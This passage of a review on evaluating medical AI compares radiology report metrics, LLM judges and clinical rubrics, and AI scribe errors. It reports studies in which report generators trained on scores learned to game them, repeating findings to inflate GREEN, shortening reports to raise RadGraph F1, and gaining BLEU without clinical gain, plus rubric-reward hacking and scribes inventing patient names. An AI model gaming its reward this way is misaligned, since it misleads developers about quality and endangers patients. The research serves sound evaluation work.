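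In *CTEST-METRIC*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on chest CT reports, which are longer and more varied than X-ray reports. In the first, a language model rephrased reports from seven AI systems without changing their clinical meaning. Depending on the system, the overlap scores and BERTScore fell by between 1% and 49%, while the change in RadGraph F1 ranged from a 42% fall to a 69% rise. GREEN was much steadier, as was CRG, a score based only on which conditions from a fixed list a report mentions.

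In the second test, the language model put one, two or several errors into the radiologists' own reports. GREEN fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with several, and RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.40. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 with several errors.

The third test used 175 reports on which the scores disagreed most. GREEN correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.70 and RadGraph F1 at 0.53, while the overlap scores and BERTScore ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. CRG, which had been very steady under rephrasing, correlated negatively. Steadiness alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a score that gave every report the same number would also be steady.

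GREEN performs far better in these tests than in Li and colleagues' test, perhaps partly because its formula suits whole reports with many findings better than short passages. Sharma and colleagues also had only two expert reviewers, and nobody independently checked that the language model had made the intended edits.

### A narrow range of scores

BERTScore has a narrow range, and if it usually varied by only 0.03, a fall of 0.02 would matter. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) give examples from their company's evaluation of X-ray models. For one chest X-ray, an acceptable report scored 0.855, and one with an effusion wrongly ruled out scored 0.843. For one pelvic X-ray, a good description of a bone lesion scored 0.899, and the two-word answer "Pelvic asymmetry" scored 0.812.

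Mall and colleagues conclude that right and wrong reports can score within 0.01 to 0.09 of each other. That range comes from only these two pairs, which they picked as illustrations, and the right report scored higher in both. A better example from the same set involves two different scans, where the correct diagnosis "Cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck) and the non-answer "Cannot be determined from this image" both scored 0.819. If a useless answer can score 0.82, a new model's average of 0.86 is much less impressive than it sounds.

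### Weighting findings by their consequences

To keep normal findings from inflating a score, *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) has a language model extract only the abnormal findings from each report and weight each one. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for a non-urgent finding that would change treatment, 0.25 for a minor one, and 0 for an expected or harmless one. The model takes the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account, so a calcified aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a higher weight in a 25-year-old.

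A report earns credit for each abnormal finding it gets right. A finding with weight w earns w × w/(w + E), where E is the total for its attribute errors, such as a wrong side or size. Each significant attribute error adds 0.5 to E. The score is the sum of these credits minus the weights of any false findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. A report that calls everything normal scores 0 if the reference contains a finding that matters, and a worse report scores below zero.

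Under this formula, the report with the pneumothorax on the wrong side gets the same score however many normal findings it lists. But the score is 0.67 if the pneumothorax is urgent and only 0.50 if it isn't, because an urgent finding has twice the weight while the penalty for a wrong side stays at 0.5. Baharoon and colleagues want to give partial credit to a report that draws the radiologist's attention to the right problem. That makes sense when a radiologist will check the scan, but less so otherwise.

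On ReXVal, CRIMSON and GREEN agreed about equally well with the radiologists' counts of significant errors. Across the dataset's four groups of candidate reports, τ ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and from 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN, and each scored higher in two groups. BLEU ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. CRIMSON's weighted error counts reached 0.77 to 0.80, but GREEN's plain error counts were only slightly lower, at 0.71 to 0.80.

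The difference was much larger on 30 difficult comparisons that Baharoon and colleagues wrote. Three radiologists agreed on the right order for each. CRIMSON passed all 30 and GREEN passed 10. The cases test the principles behind CRIMSON, such as sensitivity to the patient's age, which GREEN isn't given. The results show that CRIMSON works as its designers intended, but a test by other people would be stronger evidence that it's better overall.

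Leaving out normal findings also has a drawback. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lung, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important line in the report, but CRIMSON does not lower the score of a report that omits it.

### Matching finding by finding

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) keeps the normal findings and splits the comparison into three steps. A language model first extracts every finding from each report separately. In a second call, it matches findings about the same organ and abnormality, whatever the wording, and software checks that no finding is missing. Fixed rules and the language model then grade the differences. The rules compare details such as the side of the body, so in the pneumothorax example they would count "right" against "left" as one error. "Tiny collection of air" would match "small pneumothorax", so that report should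 have no errors.

Each error is given the same urgency as the finding it concerns, and the main result is the number of significant errors. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" counts as critical if the doctor asked about a clot, while leaving out a routine remark carries no penalty.

Corbière and colleagues also built a test set of 300 chest and abdominal CT reports with planted errors, and two radiologists read each report. The table gives Kendall's τ. The "single request" column shows the results when the researchers simply asked the same language model how many significant errors a report contained.

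| Test | CRIMSON | RadMatch | Single request | Radiologists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Body CT, significant errors | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Body CT, all errors | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

RadMatch agrees with radiologists better than CRIMSON does, but the single request does about as well as RadMatch, and better on all errors in CT. GREEN's plain error count also reached 0.79 on ReXVal. The three steps therefore don't make the count more accurate, but they add a record of which finding caused each error, which a person can inspect and correct.

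Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 scans and confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often about which errors were significant, accepting that label for only 75 of 100 errors. Each radiologist saw RadMatch's decision before confirming or changing it, which probably raised these rates somewhat.

The radiologists agreed with each other much less on significant errors (0.40) than on all errors (0.69). Some of the remaining gap between scores and experts may therefore be impossible to close, because the experts disagree about which errors matter.

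Using a newer language model doesn't seem to help much either. Corbière and colleagues tried eight models in RadMatch, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Gemma 4 31B, a free model that runs on two consumer graphics cards. Only a very small model did much worse.

RadMatch can also help identify what report generators get wrong. As a baseline, Corbière and colleagues used a template report that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests of CT models, the model's reports had more significant errors than the template, mostly because the models added findings that weren't in the reference. One model, Merlin, mentioned a hysterectomy in 84% of its reports on one dataset, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. Some chest X-ray models beat the template. The best had 2.08 significant errors per report on a large hospital dataset, compared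 with 2.53 for the template.

None of these methods uses the scan. They all treat the radiologist's report as the truth, so the model's report loses points if it correctly identifies a fracture the radiologist overlooked. Corbière and colleagues estimated how much this could affect their comparison. On two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of the best model's unsupported findings would have to be correct for it to match the template.

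### Catching errors without objecting to everything

A score can agree well with radiologists on average and still be useless for deciding whether a particular report is safe. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the 400 pairs from *ReEvalMed* and required a yes-or-no answer for each on whether the report contained a clinically significant error. They measured both *discrimination*, the share of significant errors that a method flags, and *robustness*, the share of harmless changes that it does not flag.

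For methods that return a number, Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximized the lower of the two rates. They also asked eight language models directly.

| Method | Significant errors flagged | Harmless changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
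| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |

Most of the language models caught nearly every significant error but also flagged harmless rewording. Qwen3-8B flagged 92% of the harmless changes, so its warnings did little to distinguish them from significant errors. GPT-5.1 would send 575 of every 1,000 sound reports back for review. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at both catching significant errors and accepting harmless changes.

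The BLEU row shows how much the results depend on how the test was built. Guessing would get 50% on both measures, so 19% is far worse than chance. Reversing BLEU, so that it flagged every report that closely resembled its reference, would get about 81% on both, slightly better than CRIMSON. This works here because the pairs with significant errors share more text. A method that used this accidental clue could do well without medical knowledge, so the high results need confirmation on pairs that share equal amounts of text.

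Lu and colleagues tried splitting the task in two, with one request to find the differences and another to judge how serious each one is. This raised GPT-5.1's robustness from 42.5% to 69.5% at little cost in discrimination, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 84% to 51%. They had more success with training. After practice on 4,000 artificial pairs, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, flagged 75.5% of the significant errors and let 80% of the harmless changes through, up from 49% and 9%. The instructions for writing those pairs came from an analysis of the test cases, however, so the model may do less well on other kinds of error. (Language models also judge answers to medical questions, where there is often no reference report to compare with.)

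### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use these scores to train report generators, and the model can then learn to exploit any flaw in the score. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had a model called CheXagent write four reports for each of 80,000 training examples. GREEN scored the four against the radiologist's report, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Hein and colleagues then picked the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score.

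The average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, although the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text was repetition. GREEN's formula may explain this, because repeating correct findings can raise the score. A report with three correct findings and three errors scores 0.50. If it states the correct findings twice and the language model counts them again, it has six matches and three errors, and scores 0.67.

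The 2.5-fold growth was the largest. With four other training methods, reports grew to between 1.1 and 2.0 times their original length. Reports from a newer model, CheXagent-2, grew from 46.8 words to 60.9, close to the radiologists' average, which may have been an improvement. Hein and colleagues also tried a length correction. When a report was longer than the reference, they divided its GREEN score by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's. Choosing the settings with this corrected score reduced the growth from 2.5 times to 1.2.

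Training on GREEN did improve the reports somewhat. With the corrected settings, CheXagent's average on a separate score, which checks for 14 common chest findings, rose from 47.9 to as much as 51.7. Surprisingly, training on BERTScore raised it further, to 54.6. Hein and colleagues suspect that the model exploited GREEN more than BERTScore. Another reason may be that BERTScore was used only to rank four reports by the same model on the same scan. These reports are probably similar in style, so more of the difference in their wording would come from their content.

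Using a different score as the reward produced the opposite fault. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025), rewarding a model for its RadGraph F1 shortened its reports from 207 characters to 93. RadGraph F1 rose slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, but GREEN fell from 29.1 to 23.5 and the main score for common chest findings fell from 49.0 to 34.1. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes another way to exploit RadGraph F1, by stringing together frequent medical terms without forming proper sentences. When Gundersen and colleagues combined RadGraph F1 with two other scores in the reward, every measure they used improved, including GREEN, which was not part of the reward, and the reports became somewhat shorter.

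Training can also raise a score without much changing the clinical content of the reports. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that was first trained for clinical accuracy and then rewarded for word overlap. The second phase more than doubled its BLEU score, from 0.046 to 0.097, but only raised its clinical F1 from 0.514 to 0.516. A developer who published only the BLEU scores could therefore have made the model appear much improved.

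## Do language-model judges and rubrics notice wrong facts?

When a parent asks a chatbot about a sick child, there is usually no reference answer to compare the reply with, and doctors can't read thousands of replies. Developers therefore often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores an answer, looks for faults in it or picks the better of two. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. Where researchers had compared the judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. As with the radiology scores, a judge can agree with experts on average and still miss a particular error.

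Many evaluations also give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria that it checks one by one. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, has about 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

score = points earned / total of the positive points.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how a wrong fact can go unnoticed. A chatbot's answer about a child's ear infection suggested a painkiller such as ibuprofen, and a language model changed "ibuprofen" to "aspirin". In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The rubric below is invented.

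| Criterion | Points | Ibuprofen answer | Aspirin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests medicine for the pain | 3 | Met | Met |
| Asks how old the child is | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −6 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 8/12 = 67% | 8/12 = 67% |

The judge applied the rubric correctly, since both answers suggest medicine for the pain and the rubric's author didn't think to rule out aspirin. Adding the criterion "The advice is medically accurate" could catch the swap, but only if the judge has learned that aspirin is dangerous for children and applies that fact when grading.

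A wrong fact can go unpenalized because no criterion covers it or because the judge doesn't recognize the error. In both cases the answer still gets credit for things that are easy to see, such as a clear layout, professional vocabulary and a mention of each expected topic.

### Headings and bullet points

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether layout alone affects a judge's choice. A language model answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared the versions in both orders and could call a tie, which was the right verdict.

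Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B 0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. The order of the answers had hardly any effect.

To check whether the markdown versions really were better to read, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%.

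This human comparison is weak. Sixty verdicts are too few to distinguish 57% from an even split, and the gap between 57% and 73%, the lowest rate among the four judges, could be due to chance. One of the two annotators also designed the study. The annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the choice was close to arbitrary for people. The evidence for the judges' preference is stronger because it comes from 100 comparisons per judge, but Soumik ran the tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

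Clear layout can help readers. Numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow, and the urologists in Glienke's trial preferred structured reports to free text. This may partly explain the judges' preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but their scores for creative writing were only 0.25 and 0. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage in technical answers.

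If the purpose is to find the answer that is easiest to use, a judge should give some credit for layout. But when one overall score covers both layout and accuracy, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. In Soumik's pairs, neither version contained an error that the other lacked, so they show that layout can decide between equally accurate answers, but not whether or how often it outweighs a wrong fact.

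### Plain right answers against polished wrong ones

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They had a language model improve the look of the wrong answer in pairs of right and wrong answers. In 500 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, the wrong answer got typeset equations, step headings and labels, while the right one stayed in plain text.

They built two more sets of 500 from questions about common misconceptions. In one, the wrong answers used confident phrases and the right ones hedged. In the other, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, while the right ones cited nothing. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

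| Judge | Polished layout | Confident wording | Invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Layout rarely misled these judges. They chose wrongly 2% to 9% of the time, and some of those errors may not be due to layout, since the main results include no comparison with the same pairs in matching formats. A judge can check school mathematics by calculating the answer, so the result may not carry over to facts it has to know.

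Invented citations misled the judges much more than confident wording did. Gemma 4 did no better than chance. Harder questions probably don't explain this, because the pairs with confident wording came from the same source and the judges did well on those. A citation makes a claim more credible, and a judge that can't look up the study can check the claim only against what it learned in training.

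For the last column, Yin and colleagues warned the judge about the bias. They also tried asking it to criticize its own verdict, which helped less with citations. Of the 106 pairs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had originally chosen wrongly, the warning corrected 62 and the self-criticism 28. Typically, the judge recognized in its critique that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

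The gain from the warning may be partly an artifact of the test. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that distrusted every citation would score 100%. Outside the test, answers also cite real studies, and such a judge would wrongly mark them down. A fairer test would include correct answers with genuine references.

### A legal examination

The most striking disagreement between a language-model judge and human experts comes from law. Members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, must pass an exam that includes writing a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three language models. The official examiners marked the models' papers, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria drawn from the examiners' documents.

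| Marks for GPT-4.1 / Claude 4 Sonnet / Bielik 2.6 | Examiners | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (of 30) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (of 30) | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (of 20) | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Language and style (of 10) | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total, including logic (of 100) | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

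A pass requires 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three papers scored below 50 and contained fundamental errors, but the judge would have given each of them a high mark.

On legal provisions, the examiners found that Claude cited articles that don't exist and misread others. GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings and addressed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Bielik, a small Polish model, mostly repeated provisions from the exam question without interpreting them. The judge gave all three 28 out of 30 despite their different faults, which suggests that it wasn't checking the provisions at all.

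For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the marks fit the idea that a judge credits presentation. The judge and the examiners differed by only one point on language, and the examiners said that GPT-4.1's paper had at first looked like a genuine ruling to them. But presentation can't explain the marks for Bielik, because this judge was lenient about everything, including form. It gave Bielik's paper 15 out of 20 for construction, where the examiners gave 1, and 4 out of 5 for legal terminology, where they gave 0.

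Karp and colleagues say in their results section that the judge received the correct legal analysis along with the criteria, but they don't mention this when they describe their method. If the judge did have the analysis, its marks are even harder to defend.

The experiment used only three papers, one prompt and one judge, a 2024 model. It shows that a judge can be badly wrong about expert content even with an official marking scheme, but a newer judge might do much better.

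### Planting one error in each answer

Farrow and colleagues ran a far larger test of rubrics. They compared each answer's score with the score of a nearly identical copy that contained one added error. If the copy didn't score lower, the rubric had missed the error.

They used HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. HealthBench Professional covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as drafting a note or weighing treatments. LiveMedBench takes its cases from medical discussions online. The procedure had five steps:

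1. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. An error type went forward only if both agreed.
3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rewrote the answer with one such error. It did not see the rubric, so it couldn't aim for the gaps.
4. A program checked that the edit was small enough. For a dosage error, the limit was about six words or word pieces removed and six added. A language model then checked that the error was there, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read well. Failed edits got one more try.
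5. The benchmark's usual judge scored both versions, one criterion at a time.

For each pair, let S(a⁺) be the score of the original and S(a⁻) the score of the version with the error. Over N pairs, the main measure is

AUROC = (1/N) Σ ( 1[S(a⁺) > S(a⁻)] + ½ · 1[S(a⁺) = S(a⁻)] ),

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A pair therefore counts 1 if the original scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if the version with the error scores higher. A rubric that always prefers the original gets 1. One that always gives equal scores gets 0.5, as does one that guesses.

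| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Score unchanged | Version with the error scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how often the added error lowered the score. An added error shouldn't raise a score, so most of the increases, which occurred in 11.2% of pairs, must come from the judge's inconsistency. The same inconsistency will have lowered some scores by chance. When the same judge graded the HealthBench pairs again on another day, the outcome changed in 13% of them. If chance raises and lowers scores about equally often, the error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of HealthBench pairs, 9% of LiveMedBench pairs and 3% of HealthBench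 Professional pairs.

HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. With so few, it is unlikely that any criterion covers the altered fact.

### Which errors matter, and which ones lower the score

To check whether the added errors were trivial, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 of the HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the added error highlighted, and said whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs.

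The table compares the reviewers' answers with the HealthBench scores for each type of error. The reviewers' percentages come from only 18 reviews per type, so small differences between them mean little.

| Error | What the altered answer does | Reviewers: could change care | Original scored higher | Score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% |
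| Treatment error | Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends something unsafe for this patient | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% |
| Over-triage | Sends a patient with a minor problem to emergency care | 72% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| Omission | Leaves out an essential step or warning | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% |
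| Overgeneralisation | Applies a finding to people it doesn't cover | 67% | 20.3% | 69.7% |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong dose or timing | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a diagnosis without support | 72% | 19.0% | 66.8% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study or guideline | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% |
| Overconfidence | States an uncertain conclusion as certain | 67% | 17.8% | 72.6% |
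| Threshold error | Gives the wrong target or cut-off number | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% |
| Failure to seek information | Doesn't ask for details it needs (only six pairs) | 56% | 0% | 67.0% |

Invented evidence accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it matters. One altered answer cited an invented registry for a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. Some unchanged scores may therefore be defensible.

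About 70% of wrong doses and thresholds left the score unchanged, even though every reviewer who saw one thought it could change care. The rubrics did best on under-triage. An author who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain will naturally include a criterion about going to hospital, but can't list every number that a model might get wrong.

A better judge helped only a little. Farrow and colleagues had three judges score 2,039 HealthBench pairs in which a different model had added the errors. The original scored higher in 30.8% of pairs with GPT-4.1, 39.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40.9% with GLM 5.2, but a tie was still the most common result for each. GLM 5.2 also scored the version with the error higher in 17.2% of pairs, so much of its apparent improvement was probably noise.

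The rubrics were also worse at detecting errors in answers from better models. AUROC was 0.664 when OpenBioLLM-70B, a weak medical model, wrote the answers, and 0.608 when o3 did. This is partly because o3's answers were more than twice as long, and the rubrics missed more errors in long answers. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, rubric scores will become less sensitive to errors as models improve, at least while better models write longer answers.

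These errors were all artificial, and models may make different mistakes on their own. Farrow and colleagues also didn't check whether o3's original answers contained errors. This weakens the comparison only slightly, because both versions share any original errors except where the edit replaced one.

### Criteria that name a fact

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues varied the rubric and kept the errors the same. They used 490 questions from MedHallu, a set of medical questions based on research papers. Each question comes with a right answer and a convincing wrong one, which is labeled by how many of three strong models it fooled.

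They tried three kinds of rubric. A generic one had 12 criteria that fit any question, such as "The response must be medically accurate and not contain factual errors." A program called OpenRubrics wrote roughly eight fairly general criteria per question. Another program, RubricHub, wrote roughly 29 per question, most of which named a specific fact. The table gives the AUROC on the hardest pairs.

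| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as judge | Llama3-70B as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.641 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| RubricHub | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

With the generic rubric, the result depended on what the judge knew. Qwen3-14B, the smallest model, scored below 0.5, meaning it preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. With RubricHub, Qwen3-14B did almost as well as GPT-4.1. When a criterion states that type 1 diabetes comes from an immune attack on the cells that make insulin, the judge only has to check whether the answer agrees with it.

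Farrow and colleagues then removed the 79% of RubricHub's criteria that a judge could settle by looking something up. With GPT-4.1 judging the hard pairs, AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

This drop probably exaggerates the importance of facts, because the cut also reduced the number of criteria per question from 29 to about six, and any large cut would produce more ties. Of the fact-checking criteria, 18.5% separated the right answer from the wrong one, only slightly more than the 15.0% of other criteria that did. Removing the same number of criteria at random would show how much of the drop comes from losing the fact-checking ones.

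A fairer comparison leaves out the criteria that neither answer met. These made up nearly three quarters of the fact-checking criteria, perhaps usually because neither answer mentioned the fact. Among the criteria that at least one answer met, fact-checking criteria were about twice as likely as others to tell the two answers apart. On HealthBench, too, criteria written for one question did better than criteria shared between questions, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.54.

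RubricHub also had an unusual advantage on MedHallu, because it wrote its criteria with access to the abstract of the paper that the right answer came from. A small model that only checked whether the rest of the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well as the rubric. Developers seldom have such a text for a patient's question, and if they did, they could check the answer against it directly.

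### Listing the errors or looking them up

One remedy is to add criteria for known types of error, such as "The response cites a study that doesn't exist." Farrow and colleagues added criteria for the errors in their list and tested them on part of HealthBench. The new criteria caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors.

These rates overstate the judge's ability to notice errors, since it was looking for exactly the kind of error that the researchers had planted. The new criteria also led the judge to frequently call real studies invented, especially those published after its training data ended. Yin and colleagues' test couldn't detect this mistake because none of its right answers cited anything.

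The other remedy is to look the facts up. Farrow and colleagues used a simplified version of SAFE, a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and checks whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The program extracted the added error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It did especially well on wrong doses, invented evidence and unsupported extra diagnoses, which are hard to cover with fixed criteria.

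But the check also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. If the originals were all correct, rejecting every flagged answer would discard more than half of the correct ones. With a detection rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 55.3%, the check would cut the odds of error among the remaining answers by about half. That is too small an improvement to justify using the check on its own when it rejects so many answers, though a human reviewer could still use the flags to decide which claims to look at. Farrow and colleagues suggest searching a library of clinical texts instead of the open web, but they didn't test this because of the cost.

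### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, which then doesn't penalize errors that don't lower the score. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts, each worth one point. An answer that states six of them and nothing else scores 60%. Another that states eight and adds four false claims that no criterion covers scores 80%, although a third of its statements are false. Training on this rubric would push the model towards the second answer.

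Mahmoud and colleagues showed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cited by Farrow and colleagues, that training on rubric rewards can make answers more complete but less factually accurate. GREEN had a related flaw when used as a reward, because a model could earn more by repeating itself.

OpenRubrics and RubricHub report results that look more favourable, with higher HealthBench scores for models trained with their rubrics. These gains may well reflect better answers, because HealthBench's criteria cover many things that physicians want to see. But the gains don't contradict Mahmoud's finding. HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, and in Farrow's test most wrong doses left its scores unchanged, so a model could gain points while making more such errors. To settle the question, someone would have to count the false statements in the models' answers before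 and after training.

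## Why do missing facts escape notice in AI-drafted clinical notes?

Missing facts are hard to notice because nothing in the text shows that they are absent, whereas a reader who knows the right dose can spot a wrong one. They are common in notes from *AI scribes*, programs that record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model draft the clinical note. The draft usually has standard headings, such as the patient's account, the examination, the doctor's assessment and the plan. The doctor is then supposed to read, correct and sign it.

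Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran acted consultations through three commercial AI scribes in *One note in three*. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the draft note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. A form check passes such a note if there is some text under each heading, and every sentence in the note may be true.

A doctor has to remember the conversation or go back to the recording to notice that a fact is missing. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. He added that AI scribes can only record what somebody says aloud. If a doctor notices a swollen joint and doesn't mention it, comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the omission.

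### How often scribes leave facts out

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe and rated 356 drafts from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations (made-up information) in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion is something that came up in the visit but the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's medication listed as the patient's.

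An omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note without the scribe. Having been in the room helped the physicians spot omissions, but they typically rated the notes about four hours later, apparently from memory. The survey didn't count facts that the physician had also forgotten, so the 18% figure is probably too low.

Most of the omissions seemed minor. The physicians rated 7 of the 64 as a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected them, compared with 9 of the 41 hallucinations. One of the omissions rated most severe was a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

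Fox and colleagues used language models to find the errors. They put 142 consultations through the three scribes, which produced 565 notes. A model searched each note for eleven known kinds of error and then for any others, and 5,898 suspected errors passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

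The scribes had no patient records, so some invented details to fill gaps. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded.

Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes, close to Taylor's 18%. But omissions made up only 23.1% of their verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits they cite. Their method probably explains part of this difference, because they told the two models to reject a suspected error whenever the rejection was defensible. It's easier to argue that a fact didn't belong in a note than that a suspect dose was right. The models upheld about 32% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements, but only 6% of the suspected omissions.

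They also measured how much the instruction mattered by reviewing 115 of the notes again.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third for disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

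The rate of one note in three is therefore near the strict end of a very wide range. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples without knowing the models' verdicts. Of the errors the models had accepted, one clinician upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld all 12. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real. This suggests the strict count is too low, although clinicians may tend to agree with whatever somebody flags.

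In 22 consultations, one product left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. For example, one note gave advice for gastroenteritis but never named the illness. These omissions occurred with both of the product's note templates, so the cause is probably how the product builds its notes rather than chance mishearings.

### What a quality questionnaire rewards

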